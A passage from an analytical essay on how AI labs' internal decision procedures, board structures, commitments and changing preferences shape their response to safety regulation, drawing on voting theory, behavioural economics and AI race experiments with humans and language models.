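| Third vote | 99% | 0% | 1% | A and C |

After three votes, each won by two to one, Team A has almost everything. Teams B and C could have prevented this by looking further ahead, so a real lab would probably not reach this extreme. But safety's share of compute could still depend heavily on who makes the proposals.

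Richard Cyert and James March anticipated part of this problem in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition of managers, employees, shareholders and others who make decisions through bargaining and compromise. They thought this contradicted the idea that a firm has a goal of its own. Csaszar and Eklund believe they have resolved the contradiction, because their method produces a utility function for the whole coalition. They apply it to decisions to approve or reject a single project, and leave majority voting to future work. The budget votes show a limit of this approach, since no utility function can rank low above medium, medium above high, and high above low.

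### Procedures at OpenAI and Anthropic

The labs' published rules combine several of these procedures:

| Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Release of a model at OpenAI | The chief executive or a named deputy, after advice from an internal group. The board can reverse the decision. |
| Approval of a risk report at Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Approval of an Anthropic risk report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals | The same two people, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
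| Whether an Anthropic risk report is "significantly redacted" | Any one of those four |
| Choice of most of Anthropic's directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| General shareholder votes at Anthropic | The founders' company, which has 50.1 percent of the votes |

The rows on risk reports come from version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026. The chief executive and the officer normally decide whether the company's assessment of its own risks is adequate, then inform the board and the Trust. They need both bodies' approval if the case for going ahead relies largely on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. If each of the four would independently approve 80 percent of such reports, the extra approvals cut the share that passes from 64 to 41 percent. The policy therefore makes it harder for Anthropic to justify a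 risk by pointing to its rivals, although the four may see competition in much the same way, which would weaken the effect.

The policy also requires Anthropic to obtain an outside review when a public risk report covers models that could greatly speed up AI research and omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust can each decide alone that the omissions are that serious. If each independently did so 20 percent of the time, at least one would do so 59 percent of the time. Letting any one party decide makes a firm take more risks when the decision is to approve a gamble, but here it makes the firm more careful because the decision is to require a review.

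A lab's response also depends on its rules about who proposes policy changes. Changes to Anthropic's policy start with the chief executive and the officer, so a board that wanted a stricter policy than either of them did would have to persuade them to propose it or use its wider powers over management.

Anthropic's board shows how an empty seat can shift control. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post by loops (2026), describes the board in early October 2026, before the company went public. The Trust chose directors for four of the seven seats, ordinary shareholders for two, and holders of preferred shares for one. One of the Trust's seats was vacant, so its directors were only equal in number to the other three, and the chief executive could break a tie. If the seat had been filled, the Trust's directors could have outvoted the rest.

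Under the structure Anthropic described for when it is a public company, the Trust would still choose most of the directors. The founders' company would have a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, and employees would vote only on certain limited matters. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes would generally follow those of ordinary shareholders. Public investors, who normally could not outvote the founders, could therefore decide an issue on which the founders are split.

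None of these votes directly sets a safety budget or approves a release. Popular AI notes that the Trust has no authority over day-to-day management, so it influences safety decisions mostly through the directors it picks. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but considers it a good general governance body rather than a specialist in AI safety. A shift in control from the founders to the Trust could change how Anthropic responds to a law, even if the law and everyone's views stayed the same.

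### A law that changes who decides

Lawmakers can change a lab's procedure directly. In the example of three groups that prefer safety levels of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, suppose the fine stays at 400. If a law adds two safety experts who share the safety staff's views, the middle choice rises to 0.8, as it would if the fine were doubled. If a law instead moves the decision to a three-member board on which two directors share the investors' views, the level falls to 0.2. Lawmakers might intend such a move to increase accountability, but it could reduce safety.

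A veto for the safety staff changes nothing at first, provided that the lab stays at 0.4 until a majority votes for a different level. The other two groups oppose any increase, and no majority wants a cut. But the veto matters when the fine later changes:

| Who has a veto | Safety if the fine doubles | Safety if the fine halves |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Safety staff | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Investors | 0.4 | 0.2 |

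If a lab's safety staff have a veto, safety spending rises when the law becomes stricter but does not fall when the law is relaxed. If investors have the veto instead, spending falls when the law is relaxed but does not rise when the law becomes stricter. A researcher who measured how a lab responded to one reform therefore could not assume that the opposite reform would have the opposite effect.

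If preferences form a cycle, giving one group a veto makes the result predictable but also lets that group choose the budget. Suppose the safety staff can block any change to the budget, and the groups keep voting until no further proposal can pass. If the budget starts at medium, the investors and safety staff vote to move it to low. The product managers and safety staff then vote to move it to high, and the safety staff block any further change. In the same way, a veto would give investors the low budget or product managers the medium one.

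A veto over releases lowers the chance of approval by an amount that depends on how often the two decision-makers agree. Suppose a chief executive who has been deciding alone approves 60 percent of models, and a new safety officer with a veto would approve 40 percent. If their judgments are independent, 24 percent of models pass. If the officer approves only models that the chief executive also approves, 40 percent pass. A lab that can choose its own officer could appoint someone who approves 95 percent of models. If judgments are again independent, 57 percent would pass, almost as many as before.

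A law giving a safety officer a veto would change more at OpenAI, where the internal group only advises, than at Anthropic, where the officer already has to approve risk reports. At Anthropic, the law would mainly stop the company from removing that requirement, which it can now do by changing its own policy. At either company, the effect would also depend on who could appoint and dismiss the officer.

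## What fails when preferences are not stable

A formula such as s = qF/k predicts a lab's response to a reform only if the same ranking of outcomes determines the lab's choices before and after the reform. A group whose preferences form a voting cycle has no such ranking. A lab can also lack one when its members' preferences don't form a cycle, and even when a single person decides.

### What stability does in the argument

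In the one-lab example, raising safety from 0.4 to 0.8 costs the lab 24 more and cuts the expected fine by 0.04F, where F is the fine. The lab gains from this step if F is above 600 and loses if it is below. Every other pair of safety levels also has a single threshold, above which the lab prefers the higher level, so a higher fine never leads the lab to choose less safety.

This is the single-crossing condition again, applied to fines instead of committee members. In *Monotone Comparative Statics*, Milgrom and Shannon (1994) derived a condition of this kind that is necessary and sufficient for the best choice to move in one direction as circumstances change. The condition requires the lab to weigh safety against money the same way before and after the reform.

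A lab can fail the condition even if every member satisfies it. Quah and Strulovici, in *Aggregating the single crossing property*, start from the fact that two functions can each cross zero once while their sum does not. Suppose a lab adds a safeguard whenever its two members' gains from it sum to more than zero:

| Gain from the safeguard | Low fine | Medium fine | High fine |
|---|---|---|---|
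| First member | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second member | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Lab | 1 | −1 | 5 |

The first member always wants the safeguard, and the second wants it only when the fine is high. Yet raising the fine from low to medium makes the lab drop the safeguard.

### Four ways a ranking can change

Time inconsistency means planning an action for later and then rejecting it when the time comes, despite having learned nothing new. A lab might sincerely plan to pause next year, then refuse when that year arrives.

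A ranking can also depend on how someone asks the question. In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a small win and one with a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference while answering, rather than recalling one they already had. A new law can change the question as well as the payoffs. Once a law introduces a fine, a release committee may go from asking whether a model is safe enough to asking how much a shortfall would cost.

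A fine can weaken other motives for safety, an effect economists call crowding out. Suppose that employees who care about safety respond to any shortfall by resigning or working less hard, which costs the lab 20(1 − s). With the original fine of 400, the lab chooses s = 0.6. If the government raises the fine to 500 and nothing else changes, s rises to 0.7. But employees may come to see a shortfall as something the company pays for, as parents came to see lateness when Israeli day-care centres began to fine them for collecting their children late. If the employees' pressure disappears, s falls to 0.5 even with the higher fine.

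Finally, the people who make a lab's decisions may leave. Even if each person's preferences are stable, the lab's choices before and after they leave reflect different people's preferences. An outsider who doesn't know who made the decisions could mistake the effect of a new chief executive for a response to a new law.

### Two directors who never change their minds

Time inconsistency can arise without a weak-willed decision-maker. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that groups cannot avoid it under fairly general conditions. Suppose the members discount the future at different rates, and the group combines their preferences into one score for each plan. If the group respects unanimous preferences and no single member dictates the result, its choices must be time-inconsistent.

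A hypothetical board gives equal weight to the views of its two directors. One has a yearly discount factor of 0.5, so a benefit a year away is worth half as much as one today, and the other has a factor of 0.9. The board is considering a pause next year that would cost 1 and bring a benefit of 1.36 a year later.

Today, the cost is one year away and the benefit is two years away:

- cost: (0.5 + 0.9)/2 × 1 = 0.70
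- benefit: (0.5² + 0.9²)/2 × 1.36 = 0.72

The board approves the pause. A year later, the cost is immediate and the benefit is one year away:

- cost: 1
- benefit: (0.5 + 0.9)/2 × 1.36 = 0.95

The board now rejects the pause, although neither director has changed their mind. The impatient director opposed it both times because, when the cost is due, the benefit of 1.36 is worth only 0.68 to that director. The patient director, who values the benefit at 1.22, supported it both times. Only the strength of their preferences changed. Two years ahead, the impatient director gives little weight to either the cost or the benefit, so the patient director's view prevails. When the cost is immediate, the impatient director gives it full weight.

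The effect grows with distance. For a pause that costs 1, the board today would require these benefits:

| Start of the pause | Smallest benefit, one year after the start, that the board accepts |
|---|---|
| Now | 1.43 |
| In one year | 1.32 |
| In two years | 1.24 |
| In three years | 1.19 |

The required benefit falls towards 1.11, the level the patient director would require if deciding alone. If the benefit is between 1.32 and 1.43, the board will promise every year to pause the next year but never do it.

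In a 2011 version of the paper, Jackson and Yariv give company boards as an example of groups whose members may differ in this way, because directors differ in age and investments. They also show that any weighted sum of such members' preferences produces this bias towards the present. In the experiments in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014), one participant chose between payment streams for others with different discount factors. Three quarters of these "social planners" were also biased towards the present, and fewer than 2 percent were time-consistent.

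The result depends on how the board decides. If directors vote yes or no on this one pause, strength of feeling does not count, so each director votes the same way in both years and the outcome does not change. However, voting on several spending plans can produce cycles. A lab in which one person decides also avoids this source of reversals, as long as that person is consistent. The reversal is therefore most likely when directors bargain towards a compromise that reflects how strongly each feels.

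### Whether a group can keep its plan

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that the proof tacitly assumes time invariance, meaning that the group evaluates the future in the same way at every date. Without this assumption, a group can be time-consistent without a dictator if its members' weights change over time in the right way.

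Each director's weight has to shrink each year in proportion to that director's own discount factor. Next year, the weights would be in the ratio 0.5 to 0.9, or 36 percent for the impatient director and 64 percent for the patient one. The benefit of the pause would then be worth 1.03, more than its cost, and the board would go ahead with it. After five years, however, the patient director would have 95 percent of the weight.

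Millner and Heal think fixed weights are often a poor description of a single group that stays together, such as a family or a partnership. They find fixed weights more plausible when one group succeeds another, because newcomers have no reason to honour weights their predecessors agreed on. A board of directors has features of both. The same people may sit on it for years, but a one-director-one-vote rule does not shift influence towards the patient members, and the weights are set afresh with every new appointment.

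A lab can therefore break a pledge that it made sincerely. When a lab revises its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, the cause could be a reversal of preferences, new information or pressure from rivals. The timing of a government's request also matters. The two directors would refuse to pause immediately but would support a binding pause for next year. When that date came, the board would lobby for repeal.

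A fairly small penalty would make the board keep its promise to pause. Next year, the board will see the pause as a loss of about 0.05, so any penalty larger than that will make it carry out the pause. The board would accept the penalty today because it approves of the pause and expects never to incur the penalty. A voluntary commitment can do the same only if breaking it would harm the lab enough through lost reputation, staff or customers.

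### Commitment against flexibility

A penalty large enough to guarantee the pause would also force the board to pause after learning that the pause was useless. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies how much freedom people should leave themselves when they expect both temptation and useful information. The paper is about saving, but its model also fits a lab that has to divide its compute.

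Suppose a lab will have 100 spare chips to split between a product launch and safety work. By its own advance judgement, the value of a split is

θ × ln(launch chips) + ln(safety chips)

where θ measures the urgency of the launch. The logarithm means that each extra chip adds less than the one before. In advance, the lab knows only that θ will be between 0.5 and 1.5, with every value equally likely. It learns θ when the chips arrive, but it then also gives safety only β = 0.8 of the weight it had planned. No outsider can observe θ, so a rule cannot depend on it.

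| Urgency of the launch | Safety chips by the advance judgement | Safety chips if the lab is free | Safety chips with a minimum of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (θ = 0.5) | 67 | 62 | 62 |
| Medium (θ = 1) | 50 | 44 | 44 |
| High (θ = 1.5) | 40 | 35 | 44 |

The best minimum here is 44 chips. It makes no difference in the half of cases when the launch is less urgent. In the most urgent cases, it forces the lab to do more safety work than it would have wanted even in advance. Still, measured by the lab's advance judgement, the minimum reduces the average loss from bad choices by about 40 percent compared with complete freedom. A promise to use exactly 50 chips leads to almost twice the loss of making no promise.

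Amador and colleagues find that the best commitment always includes a minimum of this kind, because a person under temptation can pass off a weak excuse as a strong one. A lab with θ = 1 and β = 0.8 acts as an untempted lab would with θ = 1.25, so its choice could be legitimate. A lab with θ = 1.4 acts as if θ were 1.75, which is impossible, so it must be giving in to temptation. Letting it choose freely at that point has no advantage.

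The minimum should be stricter when temptation is stronger. If β fell to 0.6, the best minimum would be 48 chips, and it would bind in about 86 percent of cases. At β = 0.5 or below, the lab should commit to 50 chips and leave itself no choice. The two directors on the board give next year's benefits only about 8 percent less weight than they had planned, which in this model would justify a fairly loose rule.

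Whether a plain minimum is enough depends on which circumstances are likely. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the original results and showed that the best arrangement can include deliberate waste. For a lab, this could be an escape clause that lets it spend less than the minimum if it first pays for a long and expensive outside review, which only a lab with an urgent reason would do.

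A government can use the same reasoning even if the lab has no trouble sticking to its plans. In a 2005 version of the paper, Amador and colleagues apply the model to people who ignore how their choices benefit others. A β of 0.8 would then mean that a fifth of the value of safety goes to people outside the lab. The best rule in the model is again a minimum that leaves the lab free to spend more, but the comparison covers only rules that remove options, and fines and subsidies might do better.

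### The case for assuming stable preferences

Many economists prefer to assume that people's preferences are stable, though they know that people seem to change their minds. Stigler and Becker (1977) give the best-known defence of this assumption in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. Prices here include things other than money, such as time, effort and lack of skill.

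People who listen to a lot of good music tend to want more of it, which looks like a change of taste. Stigler and Becker, who use music as their main example, suggest that listening builds up skill, so people listen more because each hour produces more enjoyment, while their taste for that enjoyment stays the same.

A lab could learn in the same way. Suppose a strict law forces it to hire safety engineers and build testing tools, which lowers the cost parameter k from 100 to 80. If the legislature then restores the original fine of 400, the lab chooses s = 0.5, up from 0.4 before the law. The increase comes only from the lower cost of safety, though an observer might conclude that the law had made the lab care about it.

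Assuming stable preferences has a practical advantage. A change in tastes can explain any behaviour after the fact, and Stigler and Becker call such explanations a "convenient crutch". A researcher who has to look for a changed cost instead may find one that can be measured. But unmeasured prices can also explain almost anything. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis has no direct proof and should be judged by its usefulness. They also say they know of no important behaviour that time preference has helped to explain. That is hard to accept here, because so much depends on whether labs will give up revenue now for safety later.

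### Labs that choose at random

Becker's 1962 article "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory" had defended the standard predictions in another way, by arguing that even people who choose at random respond to prices on average, because a higher price reduces what they can afford. *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck 2006) describes the model as one in which a consumer is equally likely to pick any point within the budget.

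Suppose each lab has a budget of 100 and splits it at random between safety tests and other things, spending 50 on tests on average. If a test costs 1, the average lab buys 50 tests, and if the price doubles it buys 25. The average number of tests falls when the price rises, even though the labs have no preferences.

According to a passage quoted by Fresh Economic Thinking, the main evidence that households behave as if they were rational equally supports the view that they behave as if they were irrational. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* uses Becker's model to argue that such "as if" defences are weak. The economist Israel Kirzner raised a different objection at the time. According to Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, he replied that Becker had not really removed rationality from the argument, because the consumers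 take prices as given. Somebody still has to set those prices sensibly. For safety rules, that would be a regulator, whose own preferences may be no more stable than a lab's.

The argument is weaker for frontier AI labs than for households, especially when price changes are small. Millions of households buy bread, so random differences between them average out, but there are only a few frontier labs. If five labs split their budgets at random before and after the price of tests doubles, their average purchases of tests fall about 96 percent of the time. If the price rises by only 2 percent, they fall about 52 percent of the time, barely more often than chance.

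The argument also requires a budget that limits what the lab can do. A fine that a lab can easily pay, or cover by raising money from investors, barely changes its options, while a limit on the number of chips it may use changes them directly. The difference is even greater for the other kind of irrational consumer in Becker's article, which Peck (2004) describes as one who tries to repeat past choices whatever the price. A lab like this would ignore a moderate fine and change course only when its old plan became impossible.

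### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned against using past behaviour to predict the effects of a new policy, because people change their expectations when the policy changes. Suppose each extra 100 in fines has raised s by 0.1 in the past. The government raises the fine from 400 to 800, and a researcher predicts that s will rise from 0.4 to 0.8. But the labs doubt that a regulator would impose such a large fine, so their estimate of q falls from 10 to 5 percent and s stays at 0.4.

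Economists who accept the critique try to model what does not depend on policy, usually preferences and technology, and work out the new behaviour from that. This works here, since a researcher who knows k and asks the labs about q would correctly predict 0.4.

Unstable preferences are a deeper problem because the remedy assumes that policy does not change preferences. If a fine crowds out employees' concern for safety, a motive that the researcher treated as fixed also depends on the policy. Measuring the labs' expectations more carefully would not solve this.

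### Predictions that survive

A prediction can still hold if the change in the rule is larger than any plausible change in preferences. Suppose a researcher knows only that pressure from employees is worth somewhere between 0 and 20 to the lab, and that the reform might move it anywhere in that range:

| Rule | Lowest possible s | Highest possible s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 400 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Fine of 500 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
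| Fine of 800 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Fine of 400 and an enforced minimum of 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Raising the fine from 400 to 500 could increase safety from 0.4 to 0.7 or reduce it from 0.6 to 0.5. Any fine above 600 increases safety whatever happens to the employees' motives. Doubling the fine would therefore predictably increase safety, but the increase could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6.

*A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) gives this kind of reasoning a theoretical basis. It shows that weaker conditions are enough when a researcher compares only two situations instead of a whole range. The two choices may come from different decision-makers with related aims, such as a monopolist and a social planner. A lab before and after a change of leadership is a similar case. The prediction that safety will rise holds if each extra step of safety is worth more to the new leaders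 under the new law than it was to the old leaders under the old one.

Predicting the effects of bans and hard limits requires the least information about preferences. If a government caps a lab's compute and can enforce the cap, the lab stays below it whatever its directors want and however anyone words the rule. But knowing the limit only lets us predict that the lab won't do what it forbids. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a minimum safety level of 0.4 guaranteed that level, but the product's safety still fell from 0.5. Preferences also matter if the lab can evade the limit, because it then has to choose whether to comply.

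Small incentives are the least reliable. They matter most to a lab that is nearly indifferent about whether to spend more on safety. A new director, a different question or a slightly nearer date can easily outweigh them in such a lab. Finding that a small fine has no effect therefore does not show that a large one would fail.

Claims about what is good for the labs also become doubtful. In several race models, every lab would be better off under a common rule. But in the case of the two directors, the board would judge that the pause makes it better off this year but not next year, so there is no single answer to whether the pause benefits the board. Estimates of harm to the public do not have this problem, because they depend on how safe the AI model is, not on how the lab ranks its options.

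### Telling changed preferences from changed beliefs

Suppose the two directors planned a pause for this year and then cancelled it. An outsider sees the same cancellation whether the board was inconsistent, gained a new member, lost faith in the pause or found it more expensive. Asking the board about a pause one year ahead would help to separate these explanations:

| Reason for the cancellation | Would the board approve the original pause for next year? | Where the evidence would be |
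|---|---|---|
| The board is time-inconsistent | Yes | The same directors, forecasts and costs as before |
| A director with a factor of 0.6 has replaced the patient one | No | Membership and voting records |
| The expected benefit has fallen from 1.36 to 1.2 | No | Forecasts that the directors wrote down |
| The cost has risen from 1 to 1.2 | No | Contracts for compute, customers' deadlines and rivals' release dates |

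Written forecasts are especially useful if directors make them before they know which decision they will want to defend. If a lab regularly recorded its estimates of risk, enforcement and cost, a researcher could check whether the estimates changed when the decision did. If neither the estimates nor the constraints changed, a change in preferences becomes the more likely explanation.

Framing is easier to test. A researcher can give the same release decision to two randomly chosen groups of employees, describing the penalty as a fine to one and as a fee to the other. If the groups answer differently, the wording mattered, because nothing else differs between them on average.

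A repeal provides the best evidence on crowding out. In the example with pressure from employees, safety was 0.6 before the government raised the fine from 400 to 500. If the government reverses the increase and safety returns to 0.6, the employees' motive is intact. If safety settles at 0.4, the higher fine destroyed the motive and reversing the increase did not restore it. If the lab has learned to do safety work more cheaply, so that k is 80, safety ends up at 0.75. Expectations about rivals can also keep safety high after a repeal, so a researcher would also need data on costs and on those expectations.

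All of these tests have to allow for answers that change for no apparent reason. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the comparisons in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of presentation. In the larger study, with 82 participants, people gave their usual answer over 99 percent of the time when almost everyone agreed on the right choice, but only about 86 to 88 percent in controversial cases. At that rate, a person asked the same controversial question twice would give different answers roughly a fifth of the time.

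Such reversals don't necessarily mean that anyone's values have changed. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that people forced to choose between options they cannot compare may pick at random, and so contradict themselves later. Deciding on a release that could advance science but put lives at risk could be such a choice. If a researcher surveyed a lab's reviewers once before a new law and once after it, a fifth of their answers on difficult releases might change even if the law had no effect. Asking the same questions twice before the law takes effect would show how much change to expect without it.

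## What controlled experiments and scenario exercises show

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an AI developer changed its behaviour because of its preferences, its beliefs or its costs. In an experiment, the researcher sets the payoffs and explains the rules, so there are fewer possible explanations for what participants do. But the participants are usually strangers playing for a few pounds, and their choices don't harm anyone outside the game.

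### A race between strangers

The experiment closest to the race models is reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Many ran out of time or failed a comprehension test, so the main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs. Their average age was 28.5, and 44 percent were from South Africa.

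Each player ran an imaginary company that raced against the other player's. In every round, both chose at the same time between two kinds of development:

- Safe development moved the company forward by 1 step. It earned 1 point if the rival also chose Safe and 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe.
- Unsafe development moved it forward by 1.5 steps. It earned 2.4 points against Safe and 2 against Unsafe.

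From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The company furthest ahead won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk. Losers kept their points from the rounds and faced no risk of a setback.

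The table compares players' choices with the predictions of an evolutionary model of the game, as reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026). The expected points are for each player in a pair that always makes the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Points if both always choose Safe | Points if both always choose Unsafe | Predicted share of Unsafe choices | Actual share |
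|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 2% | 56% |

At 60 percent, the model still predicts unsafe development, although both players would earn more if both were safe. A player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who is always safe finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race, that single unsafe choice carries only about a 7 percent risk of a setback. At 90 percent, the best strategy in the model is to start with Safe and then copy the rival.

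Real players hardly reacted to this difference. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they did not. People's willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict how they played either. The evolutionary model fitted the data best when its players were 200 times less sensitive to payoffs than in the version used for the table, and more likely to experiment at random.

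The group with a maximum risk of 10 percent chose Unsafe more often, as the model predicts. But the researchers added this group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. After adjustment for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference is not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a higher penalty changes behaviour, even though the penalty could cost players almost everything they had won.

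### What falling behind changes

After these results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their rival's last choice. If a player who last chose Safe had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival played Safe, the estimated chance would be about 65 percent after the rival played Unsafe.

The effect in the paper's title is less certain. The table uses the same estimates for a player who would choose Unsafe half the time if the two companies were level:

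| Choices in the previous round | Chance of choosing Unsafe when one step behind |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 57% |
| The player chose Safe, the rival Unsafe | 52% |
| The player chose Unsafe, the rival Safe | 46% |
| Both chose Unsafe | 45% |

Being behind makes a player noticeably less safe only if both players were safe in the previous round. That effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice in the race (p = 0.113). When the analysis pools all four combinations of the players' previous choices, position has no clear effect.

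If falling behind does make players choose Unsafe more often, the payoffs might be the reason. Unsafe development earns 1.4 more points per round whatever the rival does, and only winners can suffer a setback. A player who is sure to lose should therefore always choose Unsafe. By contrast, a real lab in second place would still have to pay for any disaster its model caused. A researcher could test whether people also dislike being behind for its own sake by showing them a gap that doesn't affect the prize.

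For either reason, the same law could affect a leader and a follower differently. In the one-lab example, suppose that caution costs a lab an extra 20s when it is behind, because each safeguard makes catching up harder. With the original fine, a leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.4 and a follower chooses 0.2. If a government order then delays only the leader's release and the two labs swap places, the former leader could lower its safety level to 0.2 on its next model. A rule that delays both labs equally would avoid this.

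### A fine that made parents later

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a field experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The researchers first counted late parents for four weeks. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who arrived more than ten minutes late, and the other four did not. Late arrivals at the centres with fines almost doubled. These centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but late arrivals did not fall.

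One explanation is that the fine crowded out parents' sense of obligation to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents learned something from the fine. Before it was introduced, they did not know how the centre might react if they were often late. They inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen, and still believed this after it was removed. In that case, the fine changed their beliefs but may not have changed their motives.

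If AI labs treat a modest fine as a sign that nothing worse will follow, lawmakers could prevent this by also giving the regulator the power to stop sales. But that power might not restore employees' concern for safety if the fine weakens it.

A large enough fine could still outweigh the lost motive. In the earlier example with pressure from employees, a lab that faces no fine chooses s = 0.2. If any fine removes this pressure, a fine of 100 lowers s to 0.1, and only a fine above 200 raises s above 0.2.

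Most experiments had less dramatic results than the day-care study. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polania-Reyes, 2012) surveyed fifty experiments and found that incentives were often less effective than they would be among purely selfish people, and sometimes counterproductive. Incentives also strengthened people's other motives in some cases, but less often than they weakened them. According to the survey, an incentive may weaken a motive by signalling distrust, making self-interest seem appropriate or leaving people feeling controlled.

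In their survey, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes attribute the harm less to the incentives themselves than to how people perceive them. A fine that lawmakers present as compensation for harm to the public might therefore work better than an identical one that looks like a licence fee, although nobody has tested this on AI labs.

It also matters whether an incentive weakens motives when it first appears or each time it grows. If most of the weakening comes with the first fine, a government that already fines labs can raise the penalty without weakening motives much further.

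### Do groups come closer to the textbook player?

Players in the race experiment decided alone, but several people usually take part in a lab's decisions. In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, Charness and Sutter (2012) reviewed experiments that compare group and individual decisions. They concluded that groups are more likely than individuals to choose as game theory predicts, and less likely to be swayed by biases, limits on their reasoning and social considerations.

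In the ultimatum game, one side proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both get nothing. A purely self-interested player would offer very little and accept almost any offer. Bornstein and Yaniv (1998) found that groups offered less than individuals and were willing to accept less.

No one has yet run the AI race experiment with groups, but a group that played as game theory predicts would choose Unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 60 percent and almost never at 90 percent. Individuals chose it 56 percent of the time at both levels. Groups might therefore be more dangerous than individuals under a weak rule but respond much more strongly when the rule becomes stricter.

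Discussion also tends to push a group further in the direction its members already lean, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. In 1961 James Stoner, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked people for advice on imaginary dilemmas. Groups recommended riskier options than their members had chosen alone. Later experiments found shifts towards caution when members were cautious to begin with.

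Suppose three reviewers would privately choose safety levels of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. A majority vote gives 0.7, but if they talk first, they might all settle on 0.8. Voting models cannot predict this because they hold each member's preferences fixed. Discussion could make a lab's safety committee more cautious than its members were individually, and its product team bolder. Moving a decision from one group to the other could therefore change the outcome more than one would expect from surveying their members.

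Groups therefore seem to come closer to the textbook player in how they reason about a game, but less so in having fixed goals. They also don't always get better results. Studies of mutual funds have found that team-run funds do no better than those run by individuals, and sometimes do worse.

### Can students stand in for executives?

The race lasted minutes, the bonus was at most £5 for the whole session, and a setback harmed only the player. A lab's chief executive has months to decide, takes advice from specialists and may have billions of dollars at stake. Executives may also be bolder or more patient than people who take surveys online.

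Few experiments compare executives with students directly, but Ernst Fehr and John List (2004) ran the same trust experiment with chief executives in Costa Rica and with students. One player sent money to another, who could return some of it, and in some versions the sender could threaten a fine for returning too little. The executives were more trusting and more trustworthy than the students. In both groups, people returned less when the sender threatened a fine, and they returned the most when the sender could have threatened one but chose not to.

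This suggests that an effect may have the same direction in executives as in students, even if its size differs. An experiment that finds crowding out among students is a reason to look for it at a lab, but a regulator can't use it to work out how large a fine has to be. The numbers from the race experiment are even harder to apply to a real lab, because the payoffs are so different. There are also so few frontier labs that one unusual chief executive could matter more than the average tendency of 338 players.

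### Language models as labs and regulators

Some researchers now let language models play these games, which makes it cheap to try many rules. Pham and colleagues gave the two-player race to seven models. The results for the first five rounds included these:

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
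| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average but played differently. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns of play across the models and humans. Humans used all eleven, but about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them.

Small changes to the instructions also changed the results. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in the lead. When the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63 percent) than in last place (50 percent). A researcher could therefore change one description and get the opposite answer about whether falling behind makes the model less safe.

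A model may also choose a sensible-looking move without understanding the game. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round would change the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. Frontier models would probably do much better, but researchers need to run such a test before treating a model's choices as strategy.

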